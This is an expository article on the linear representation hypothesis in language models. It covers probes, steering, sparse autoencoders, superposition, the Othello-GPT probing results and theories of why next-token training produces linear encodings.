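# The strong linear representation hypothesis in language models, and when linear encodings preserve relations

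## What does it mean for a language model to encode a feature linearly?

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in the space of their internal activity. In a language model, these properties might include the language of a text, the tense of a verb or the sex of the person a sentence is about. If the hypothesis is right, linear algebra gives access to much of what happens inside a model, because one could read a property with a dot product and change it by adding a vector. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a model learns, while the weak form covers only some. A separate question is whether a linear encoding preserves relations among the things it encodes, so that, for example, cities that are close on the map are also close inside the model. Both questions require care with the word "linear",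 which researchers use for several different claims.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Tokens are the units into which the model's software cuts text: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Most current language models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, lay out the computation. The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table. Each layer then computes two more vectors and adds them to the one it received:

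h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l. The attention part of the layer produces a(l), using information from that token and the ones before it. The feed-forward part produces f(l) and works on each token separately. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of that vector for one token at one layer. In a large model, it is a list of several thousand numbers.

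After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own unembedding vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the activation. Softmax then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the final activation is (2, 1), and the unembedding vectors of "Paris" and "Rome" are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 3 and 1, so "Paris" is e² times as probable as "Rome", or about 7.4 times.

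### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model's activations carry. Rai and colleagues give the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would count an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" as a feature just as much as "cat". The second, any property that humans understand, would exclude useful properties that a model might learn but nobody has a name for. They tentatively adopted the third, any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

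A direction is a vector considered without regard to its length, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) give the same direction. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature has a direction of its own and the activation is a weighted sum of those directions,

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is the strength with which it is present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis in the same way, as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Working out from a paragraph whether its subject is a monarch may take a great deal of nonlinear computation, and the result can still sit along a single direction. Nor does the direction have to coincide with one coordinate of the activation.

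The classic illustration uses vectors for single words. Give four words two coordinates each, the first for sex and the second for royalty:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) |
| woman | (−1, 0) |
| king | (1, 1) |
| queen | (−1, 1) |

Then king − man + woman = (1, 1) − (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1), which is queen. This works because the step from man to woman, (−2, 0), is also the step from king to queen. In real word vectors, the pattern is spread over hundreds of coordinates and holds only approximately.

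### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear map, or an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift), that a researcher fits to activations to read out a feature. For the four words above, the dot product with (0, 1) is a perfect probe for royalty because it gives 1 for king and queen and 0 for man and woman. A probe's success depends heavily on how the researcher describes the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent, so the information about the board was linearly readable under that description.

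Steering means adding a vector to activations to change a feature, and then observing the output. In the toy example, adding (−2, 0) to king gives queen and leaves royalty unchanged. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known real case, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased that feature's activation, the model wrote more about the bridge.

Researchers must know which feature to look for before they fit a probe, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For example, it might rewrite one activation as three parts "French text" plus one part "question", with zero weight on every other direction. Researchers label each direction after training, by looking at which inputs give it a nonzero weight. One early dictionary,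 for the small language model Pythia-70M, contained a direction for words beginning with "w". The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes as an over-complete basis.

A model can have more feature directions than dimensions, which is called superposition. Only as many directions as there are dimensions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the model can store further features along directions that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the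 network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features interfere with one another when their directions are not orthogonal. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1 for the feature itself, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. The network's output step adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. A small negative constant therefore removes the false readings but also reduces the true one. This works well as long as features rarely occur together. The pentagon is an extreme case because its directions are far from orthogonal. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for many more nearly orthogonal directions,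 though this doesn't establish how many a model can use.

### Three senses of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers have meant at least three things by a linear representation. One is that the differences between paired items share a direction, as woman − man and queen − king do. Another is that a linear probe can read the feature. The third is that adding a vector changes the feature in the model's output without changing other features. These claims look the same in the four-word example because it satisfies the first two exactly and would satisfy the third in any model whose output followed the coordinates.

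A linear probe can separate two groups of words even when the differences between paired words are not parallel. If queen moves from (−1, 1) to (−3, 2) and the other words stay where they are, the sign of the first coordinate still separates male from female, so a probe for sex makes no mistakes. But the step from man to woman is (−2, 0) and the step from king to queen is now (−4, 1), so the two steps are not parallel. King − man + woman still gives (−1, 1), but no word is at that point anymore.

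A probe can read a feature from activations even if the model doesn't use it. If the later layers ignore the first coordinate, a probe will still read sex from it perfectly, but adding (−2, 0) won't change the output. Lee and colleagues describe this as a confusion between how a representation forms and how the model uses it. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present in the activations, but showing that the model relies on it requires an intervention. Probes can also pick up correlated features. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for sex trained on that corpus could detect language as well, because language helps predict sex.

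Under some conditions one sense does lead to another. Take a final activation λ, and let γ(king) and γ(queen) be the unembedding vectors of the two words. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so the sum cancels in their ratio:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the male–female differences between unembedding vectors all point the same way, then one direction gives a linear readout of the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor that may vary from pair to pair. Park and colleagues prove this and a matching result for steering, but the steering result concerns a different direction. They define that direction by comparing contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," instead of output words. The two directions coincide only under a special way of measuring angles, the causal inner product. The argument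 also depends on the softmax formula, so it applies to the activation just before the unembedding. As Lee and colleagues stress, it gives no guarantee for earlier layers, where most probing and steering happens.

### Written as a sum, or readable by a linear map

A model can write features into an activation as a sum of directions even when no linear map can read them back accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the first property linear representation and calls accurate linear readout linear accessibility. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise argues that geometry and recovery need separate tests.

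The pentagon shows why. Every activation in it is a sum of feature directions by construction, but when all five features are present at strength 1, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Even if only one feature is present at a time, no linear probe can return a given feature's exact strength, because it would have to return zero for the other four directions, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to two non-parallel directions in a plane. A nonlinear decoder can recover the strength in this case, because the activation points along the direction of the one feature present.

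A less demanding standard allows some interference, as long as a threshold separates present features from absent ones. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) uses such a standard and notes that scaling up the activation vector does not help, because signal and interference grow by the same factor.

A linear readout can work even when feature directions are not orthogonal. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and another has direction (1, 1). At strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is (x₁ + x₂, x₂). Its dot product with (1, −1) is x₁, and its dot product with (0, 1) is x₂. So the vector used to read a feature may differ from the vector used to write it. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, each feature's writing vector needs to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' reading vectors.

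Conversely, a linear probe can read a feature even when the activations are not a fixed direction scaled by the feature's value. Suppose a model encodes a quantity x as the activation (x, x²). A probe can read x from the first coordinate without error, but the activations lie on a parabola, so multiplying a single direction by x cannot produce them. One could also treat x² as a second feature with its own direction, which would make the encoding linear. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

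### From word analogies to superposition

The modern history of the idea starts with word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that simple vector arithmetic on the embeddings of a neural language model could solve analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen." *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) found that Madrid − Spain + France was closer to Paris than to any other word vector, although the model was trained to predict nearby words and was never explicitly taught about capitals.

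Analogies soon became a standard test. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced word vectors trained on counts of how often words occur near each other, and reported 75.0 percent accuracy on a set of 19,544 analogy questions. Those questions covered a narrow range of relations. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) noted that over half of the semantic ones concerned capitals and countries, and introduced BATS, a test with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. GloVe vectors averaged 28.5 percent on BATS. The same vectors scored 80.4 percent on the older test, so poor training doesn't explain the low score.

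The results varied widely by relation. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors built from word counts by a matrix method. In the best setting, their accuracy was 77 percent on capitals, 25 percent on male and female pairs such as actor and actress, and zero on pairs of an animal and its shelter. The scoring was also lenient, because it excluded the three words in the question as possible answers. King − man + woman only had to be closer to queen than to any other remaining word, even if it was closer to king. A low score could mean that the vectors lack the relation, or that they encode it in a form that subtracting one word's vector from another's does not recover. BATS is therefore evidence against shared difference directions for many relations, but it doesn't establish what a linear probe could recover from the same vectors.

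Lee and colleagues trace the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper on whether people encode numerical samples along an imaginary line. Its present use dates from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues extended the idea from word vectors to the activations inside neural networks and linked it to superposition. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

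## What does the strong hypothesis claim, and what would refute it?

Elhage and colleagues described features as directions in activation space without saying whether they meant every feature or only some. Lewis Smith set out both readings in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak form is that some or many of the features a neural network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all of them are, or at least the vast majority. Smith thought considerable evidence supported the weak form, but he was sceptical of the strong form because finding many features that are directions doesn't rule out other kinds of features.

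### How many exceptions would it take?

The strong hypothesis is about all features, so a single exception refutes it, but no number of successes can prove it. The weak form is about only some features, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature was not one of the "some". Taken literally, the weak form is hardly a hypothesis anymore, since a single convincing direction proves it. Smith had said that the evidence supported it well, but when readers questioned this, he explained that he had meant only that researchers can often find uncontroversial examples. He conceded that it is a bit of a leap from there to "some or many".

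The words "vast majority" are also a problem because they require a count of features. Smith gives the example of a model that represents three shapes in three colours. The model might use six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape. A sparse autoencoder with a large dictionary might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". If the model also had one nonlinear feature, the exceptions would be one in seven on the first count and one in ten on the second. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could learn a separate direction for every example in its data. Lee and colleagues state the strong form for all features, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

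Other papers include more in the strong hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to mean that linear features are the best representation of every concept, and concludes that it is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but defines it as saying that all features are linear, universal, scalable and disentangled directions. A feature whose direction works only over a limited range of strengths would refute that version, but not the simpler claim that every feature has a direction.

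### Linearity and meaning

Smith's main contribution was to separate linearity from an assumption that often accompanies it, that each direction has a single meaning people can grasp on its own. He calls this second assumption monosemanticity, and either could be true without the other. A network might keep a counter for some internal procedure, like a program's loop counter, and store it along a direction. Nobody could interpret that direction by looking at which texts activate it, because the counter corresponds to nothing in the text. A direction that nobody can interpret is therefore not evidence against linearity. Conversely, every variable in a network might have a clear meaning even if the network stored some of them in a more complicated format than a direction.

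If both assumptions held, a long enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the model, and researchers could check the model's safety by going through the list. Smith doubted that the world divides into the simple concepts this would require. For instance, it is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of breeds. He also thought a label could leave out most of what matters. A direction that responds to Arabic text might detect only the alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, but its catalogue entry would be the same.

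His argument against strong linearity itself comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without any part of it representing that knowledge. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. If it prefers one chess move to another because of a very deep search, the reason may not be stored anywhere in the program. Smith did not think that language models run a literal search of this kind. The example counts against the further idea that a list of features would explain everything a model does. It does not refute the strong form as Smith worded it, because that form covers the features a network uses, and a reason that no variable represents may not be a feature.

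### Objections from readers

In the comments, one of Smith's readers argued that existing techniques could not distinguish a false strong form from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. Smith replied that a structure with a clear role in the computation, but no good description in terms of directions, would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Another reader suggested that the feed-forward parts of a transformer, which apply nonlinear functions, were already such a structure. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation, but noted that the work on superposition offers another, in which these parts approximately manipulate directions and the rest of what they do acts like noise.

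The feed-forward objection is weaker if the hypothesis concerns only how a model stores its results between steps, because a model can compute a feature nonlinearly and then write it along a direction. But, as noted in a related comment, if this defence allows arbitrarily nonlinear operations on directions, knowing the directions explains much less.

A researcher who had tested steering vectors at scale also commented that many concepts did not steer well. He took this as weak evidence against the strong form, but said the inference was not rigorous. Steering can also fail because the vector is a poor estimate or because later layers don't use the feature. Smith mentioned a different test, which is whether large enough sparse autoencoders converge on one true set of features. Stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that they will, but he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy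 models.

Smith later wrote that he had been too cautious and should have said in the title that the hypothesis was wrong. He stressed that it leads to a regress, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, one can then ask how the feature understands it. This argument counts against versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity, but it doesn't address whether representations are linear.

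### When the definition of "feature" decides the answer

Several of these disputes depend on what counts as a feature. If researchers count only the directions that linear probes and sparse autoencoders find, then every feature is a direction by definition, and no evidence could refute the strong form. Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. This comes close to making every feature a direction by definition, because a single neuron is one coordinate of the activation and therefore a direction.

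At the other extreme, the strong form is false for almost any model if every function of the input is a feature. Suppose a model stores two yes-or-no features, a and b, as the activation (a, b). The property "exactly one of them is present" is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A linear probe for it would need numbers w₁, w₂ and c such that w₁a + w₂b + c is positive at the first two points and negative at the other two. But the values at each pair of points add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which would have to be positive for the first pair and negative for the second. So no linear probe works, even though the activation determines whether the property holds. A useful definition of a feature has to lie between these extremes and pick out features by something other than linearity.

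### The Othello case

The Othello probes mentioned earlier are the best-known example of a wrong choice of feature. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the other colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal next moves without being given the board. They fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes had error rates above 20 percent at every layer, while nonlinear probes did far better, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model had no simple linear representation of the board.

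Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same model with different labels. Their linear probes sorted squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The accuracies were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 33.9–37.0% |
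| Guessing the most common state of each square at each move | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9–99.6% |

The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on the product of two features. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = +1, which is the "exactly one" pattern with the labels swapped. If a model has one direction for m and another for t, a nonlinear probe can compute colour from them, but a linear probe cannot.

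With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could also control the model's predictions. In 1,000 test positions, they added their probe directions to the activations to change a disc's owner. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors per position on average, against 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusted activations step by step using a nonlinear probe, had produced 0.12.

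The probing result has held up. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found probe accuracy of about 75 percent for black and white and up to 99.5 percent for mine and yours. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that earlier work found the same pattern in models that play chess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a raw score with what simple inputs predict. By that standard, the 75 percent for black and white should be compared with the 61.8 percent that guessing achieves.

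A failed linear probe therefore refutes only a claim about the feature the researcher named, and the model may still encode a closely related feature linearly. This makes the strong form a good guide for research, because it gives researchers a reason to look for better labels. It also makes the strong form hard to refute, because a defender can always say that nobody has found the right labels yet. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It isn't obvious whether to call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's formula uses.

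In Othello, the new labels have independent support, because the rules depend on whose disc is whose and the interventions worked. But the labels do not explain the whole model. From about the middle of the game onwards, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, possibly because it was using a simpler method. Success on the board's squares is enough for the weak form but leaves the strong form open.

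### Olah's definition: features with several dimensions

One can also save the hypothesis by changing what "linear" means. Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that their original definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the second claim was much deeper, and he gave it two conditions. Composition as addition means a model represents two features together by adding their representations. Intensity as scaling means it represents a feature more strongly by multiplying the feature's representation by a larger number.

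Neither condition requires a feature to have a single direction. A model might place the days of the week around a circle, so that the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the feature's strength. This would contradict the claim that every feature has one direction, but it would fit Olah's definition as long as the circle's plane is nearly orthogonal to other features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also allows a linear feature to occupy a subspace of several dimensions.

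Olah's definition does restrict the shape of such features. A vector's length represents intensity, so different values must point in different directions. Suppose a model encodes a temperature of 10 degrees as (1, 0) and 20 degrees as (2, 0). Then "20 degrees" at half strength is the same activation as "10 degrees" at full strength, so the encoding violates the definition, even though a linear probe can read the temperature perfectly. If the model instead uses (1, 1) and (1, 2), the two values point in different directions, and changing the strength of one never produces the other. Olah allows the zero point to be shifted by a constant, so an encoding along a line violates the definition only if the line passes through the shifted zero point.

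The definition would therefore include circles of days and months but not every curved encoding. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric layers. If distance from the centre encodes position, it cannot also encode intensity. Some straight encodings may also fail to qualify, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) suggests that features which hold a coordinate along a direction may conflict with mathematical linearity. The same paper found that ordered circles can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features, so a circle may not refute even the older definition.

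Olah's account also affects how many features we count. Each point on the circle has its own ray from the centre, which acts like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. Results from probing for a single property, as in Othello, therefore still support linearity in his sense. But a continuous circle has infinitely many rays, none of them special. Olah suggested that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would favour treating the circle as one multidimensional feature rather than a group of features that occur together. He was not confident that any of these definitions would last.

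### A version that one can test

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. Their repair is to fix the model, the layer, the feature, the data and a tolerance for error before making any claim. Let h(x) be the activation for input x at the chosen layer, and f(x) the correct value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if there is a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

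average over the data of loss(W h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

where the loss measures how wrong the probe's answer is and ε is the tolerance. This is a claim about forming the encoding. A claim about using it needs more: the researcher specifies an intervention on the activation, which must produce the corresponding change in the model's output.

Othello-GPT shows why each item matters. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the probe for "mine" and "yours" fails at the earliest layer, with an error of 9.1 percent of squares, and passes at later ones, where the error falls to 0.4 percent. The probe for "black" and "white" fails at every layer. With a tolerance of 30 percent, it passes at most layers, although guessing the most common state is wrong only 38.2 percent of the time. The result also depends on the data. If the test positions all have Black to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so colour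 becomes linearly readable.

A fixed tolerance can mislead when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity they needed to weight the studies correctly. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Under a tolerance of 0.5, we would conclude that the representation had broken down. But the new data also contained less information about the quantity, and the best possible R² from the full input fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Before the change, the models recovered 78 percent of what was available beyond the simplest inputs, and after it they recovered 82 percent.

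### Can a universal claim survive the repair?

Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable hypothesis should concern one specific feature. A universal claim is still possible if it is limited to a specified set of features. The claim is then that, for each feature in the set, a linear map can read it at some layer of the model, on the given data and within the given tolerance. If the set contains every feature that any probe can recover, Othello-GPT refutes the claim, because a nonlinear probe reads colour with 98.7 percent accuracy and linear probes never exceed 75 percent. Restricting the set to directions that linear methods have found would make the claim impossible to refute.

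The most promising choice is the set of features that the model uses in its later computation. This is close to the original idea of features that a model learns in order to predict the next token, and the definition doesn't involve linearity. But the universal claim then depends on tests of whether the model uses a feature, which are harder to run than probes.

Anyone stating the claim must also specify which sense of "linear" they mean. The repaired definition requires only that a linear map can read the feature. If the days of the week are represented as points on a circle, they meet this definition when the probe has to choose among seven labels, because it can compute a score for each day that is highest at that day's point. They fail it when the probe has to return a number from 1 to 7. Lee and colleagues count such circles against the strong form, which requires a single direction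 for each feature, but the circles are consistent with some claims that can be stated using their own definition.

To refute the strong hypothesis convincingly, researchers would have to show that the model uses a feature, that no linear map reads it well enough at the layers where the model uses it, and that no closely related linear feature explains the same behaviour. In 2022, the colours of Othello discs seemed to meet the first two conditions, since Li and colleagues had changed the model's moves by using their nonlinear probe to edit its representation of the colours. A year later, colour turned out to fail the third condition, because a linear feature for whether each disc was "mine" or "yours" explained the same behaviour. Nobody can check every possible relabelling, so any counterexample to the strong form remains provisional, and its weight depends on how thoroughly researchers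 have looked for a linear alternative.

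## Why would next-token prediction lead to linear encodings?

During training, a language model's parameters are adjusted to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next. This objective doesn't explicitly involve directions or linear maps, but the model produces its predictions through the unembedding, which is linear. Most theoretical explanations of linear encodings start from this linearity.

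### From probabilities to parallel vectors

Let λ(x) be the final activation for a context x, and let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of token y. Recall that the softmax's sum cancels when we compare two tokens, so their log-odds are linear in the activation:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

For example, let the four toy word vectors from earlier serve as unembedding vectors: (1, 0) for "man", (−1, 0) for "woman", (1, 1) for "king" and (−1, 1) for "queen". Two contexts with different final activations then give these scores:

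| Activation | man | woman | king | queen | Log-odds, woman to man | Log-odds, queen to king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

In the first context, each male word is about 2.7 times as probable as its female partner. In the second, each female word is about 7.4 times as probable as its male partner. The two pairs have the same log-odds in every context because they have the same difference vector, (−2, 0).

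The implication also runs the other way. Suppose a model has learned that the two log-odds are equal in every context. Then

λ(x) · [(γ(queen) − γ(king)) − (γ(woman) − γ(man))] = 0

for every x. If the activations span the whole space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so the two differences must be equal. If one log-odds is always a fixed multiple of the other, the differences must be parallel. A regularity in the probabilities therefore forces a regularity in the vectors.

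Such regularities hold only approximately in real text. After "God save the", the choice between "king" and "queen" depends on who is on the throne, which has little to do with the choice between "man" and "woman". A full explanation has to cover why these regularities should hold even roughly, and what happens when they fail.

### Independent attributes in word statistics

One answer comes from the simpler setting of word vectors. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, assume that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or royal, and that each attribute independently affects which other words occur near the word. They compare how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance. Under their assumption, the ratio of these two frequencies is a product with one factor for each attribute.

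Suppose that sharing a sex multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and differing in sex multiplies it by 0.5, while the factors for royalty are 1.2 and 0.8. The ratios with the male, royal word "prince" are then:

| Word | Ratio with "prince" | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 | 0.588 |
| man | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.182 |
| queen | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | −0.511 |
| woman | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | −0.916 |

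The raw difference between king and man is 0.6, but between queen and woman it is only 0.2. With logarithms, both differences are 0.405, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum and the contribution of sex cancels when we subtract. The two differences also match for every other neighbouring word. So if we describe each word by its list of logarithms, king, man, woman and queen form an exact parallelogram, however strong the effects of the attributes are. The raw ratios give near-perfect parallelograms only when the effects are weak and similar in strength, and the vectors have few dimensions.

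These vectors also need few dimensions. With d attributes there can be 2ᵈ different words, but Korchinski and colleagues show that the table of logarithms has rank at most d + 1. Eight attributes would give 256 words, and nine dimensions would be enough to hold their vectors. The model also explains why analogies persist when researchers delete the word pairs that exemplify them from the co-occurrence statistics. The contrast between male and female words also affects how often they occur with the rest of the vocabulary, so removing a few entries has little effect.

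In a test using statistics from Wikipedia, vectors built from logarithms solved more of the standard analogy questions than vectors built from raw ratios, as the theory predicts. The theory could also help explain why analogy scores vary so much between relations. For example, actor and actress plausibly differ in the same attribute as king and queen, but it is hard to name an attribute that separates every animal from its shelter.

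Still, this theory is about word statistics, not transformers. Even the word vectors from *word2vec*, the method behind the 2013 analogies, are only roughly a linear function of these logarithms, and *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) reports a correlation of only about 0.55 for many words. The theory also assumes discrete attributes. For continuous features such as dates, a similar argument starts from translation symmetry, meaning that how often two dates occur together depends only on the gap between them.

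### What gradient descent adds

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study next-token prediction directly. In their model of text, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next token, and each combination of concept values has its own token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word refers to a royal person but leaves the person's sex open, so the word could be "king" or "queen". The concepts may depend on one another, and the fixed concepts determine the probabilities of the open ones.

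Jiang and colleagues' first theorem is a version of the log-odds argument. It assumes that whenever a context leaves a concept open, the model assigns that concept the same log-odds, whatever the values of the other concepts. The unembedding differences for that concept are then parallel, except for any component orthogonal to the activations of all such contexts, which has no effect on the log-odds there. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent. Jiang and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption for language, where words such as "nurse" and "soldier" shift the odds of "he" and "she" without ruling either out.

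Their main contribution concerns contexts that do settle the concept. After a context that demands a male word, the probability of "queen" should be zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart. Suppose that contexts demanding a male word have the activation (1, 1) and contexts demanding a female word have (−1, 1). Write the male-minus-female difference between two unembedding vectors as (u, v). Its dot product with the first activation, u + v, should be large and positive, and its dot product with the second, −u + v, should be large and negative. A simplified loss for this task is

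exp(−(u + v)) + exp(−u + v) = exp(−u) × (exp(v) + exp(−v))

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here it increases u without limit and moves v towards zero, so the direction of the difference vector approaches (1, 0) from any starting point. The task is the same for king and queen as for man and woman, so both differences end up pointing the same way. Many other vectors, such as (2, 1), would also separate the two kinds of context. Researchers call gradient descent's tendency towards the direction (1, 0) an implicit bias of the training method.

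In this example the activations were fixed. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the activations are trained together with the unembeddings, starting from orthogonal vectors of equal length, the difference between the two activations aligns with the unembedding differences. This would make the direction for reading a concept the same as the direction for steering it, which the softmax formula alone does not guarantee.

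The proofs treat the activations as entries in a table that gradient descent can change freely, whereas a transformer has to compute them from text. They also consider one concept at a time, and only contexts that fix this concept and nothing else. To test whether the result holds beyond these simplifications, Jiang and colleagues trained models on artificial data with three to seven concepts, choosing the dependencies among the concepts at random. They measured how closely the differences for each concept aligned using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The average was between 0.97 and 1.00 for unembedding vectors, and between 0.97 and 0.99 for activations. The random dependencies don't generally satisfy the log-odds assumption, so this supports the idea that gradient descent itself contributes to the linear structure. Linear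 structure also appeared when some contexts were missing from the training data, and when the models were trained with the Adam optimizer.

The results were weaker in tests on Meta's language model LLaMA-2. Jiang and colleagues took sentences from translated books in two languages, such as French and Spanish, and averaged the differences between their final activations. They compared this average with the average unembedding differences for 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words. As the theory predicts, the French–Spanish activation difference was most similar to the unembedding differences for related language concepts, but the cosine similarities were well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the complexity of natural language and partly to the possibility that abstract concepts need more than one dimension. If abstract concepts do need more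 than one dimension, the theory doesn't cover them, because it includes only yes-or-no concepts. The experiment also tests only the outcome of training, so it can't show that gradient descent caused that outcome.

### Must models with the same predictions share linear structure?

Linear structure could result from what a model predicts, or it could be an accident of how one particular model learned to predict it. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by comparing models that assign exactly the same probabilities to every next token.

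Such models can have different geometry, so the predictions alone do not determine which words are neighbours. In the four-word example, multiplying the first coordinate of every activation by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10 leaves all the dot products, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. The steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" both shrink from (−2, 0) to (−0.2, 0), so they are still parallel. But the distance from "man" to "woman" falls from 2 to 0.2 while the distance from "man" to "king" stays at 1, so "man" is now closer to "woman" than to "king".

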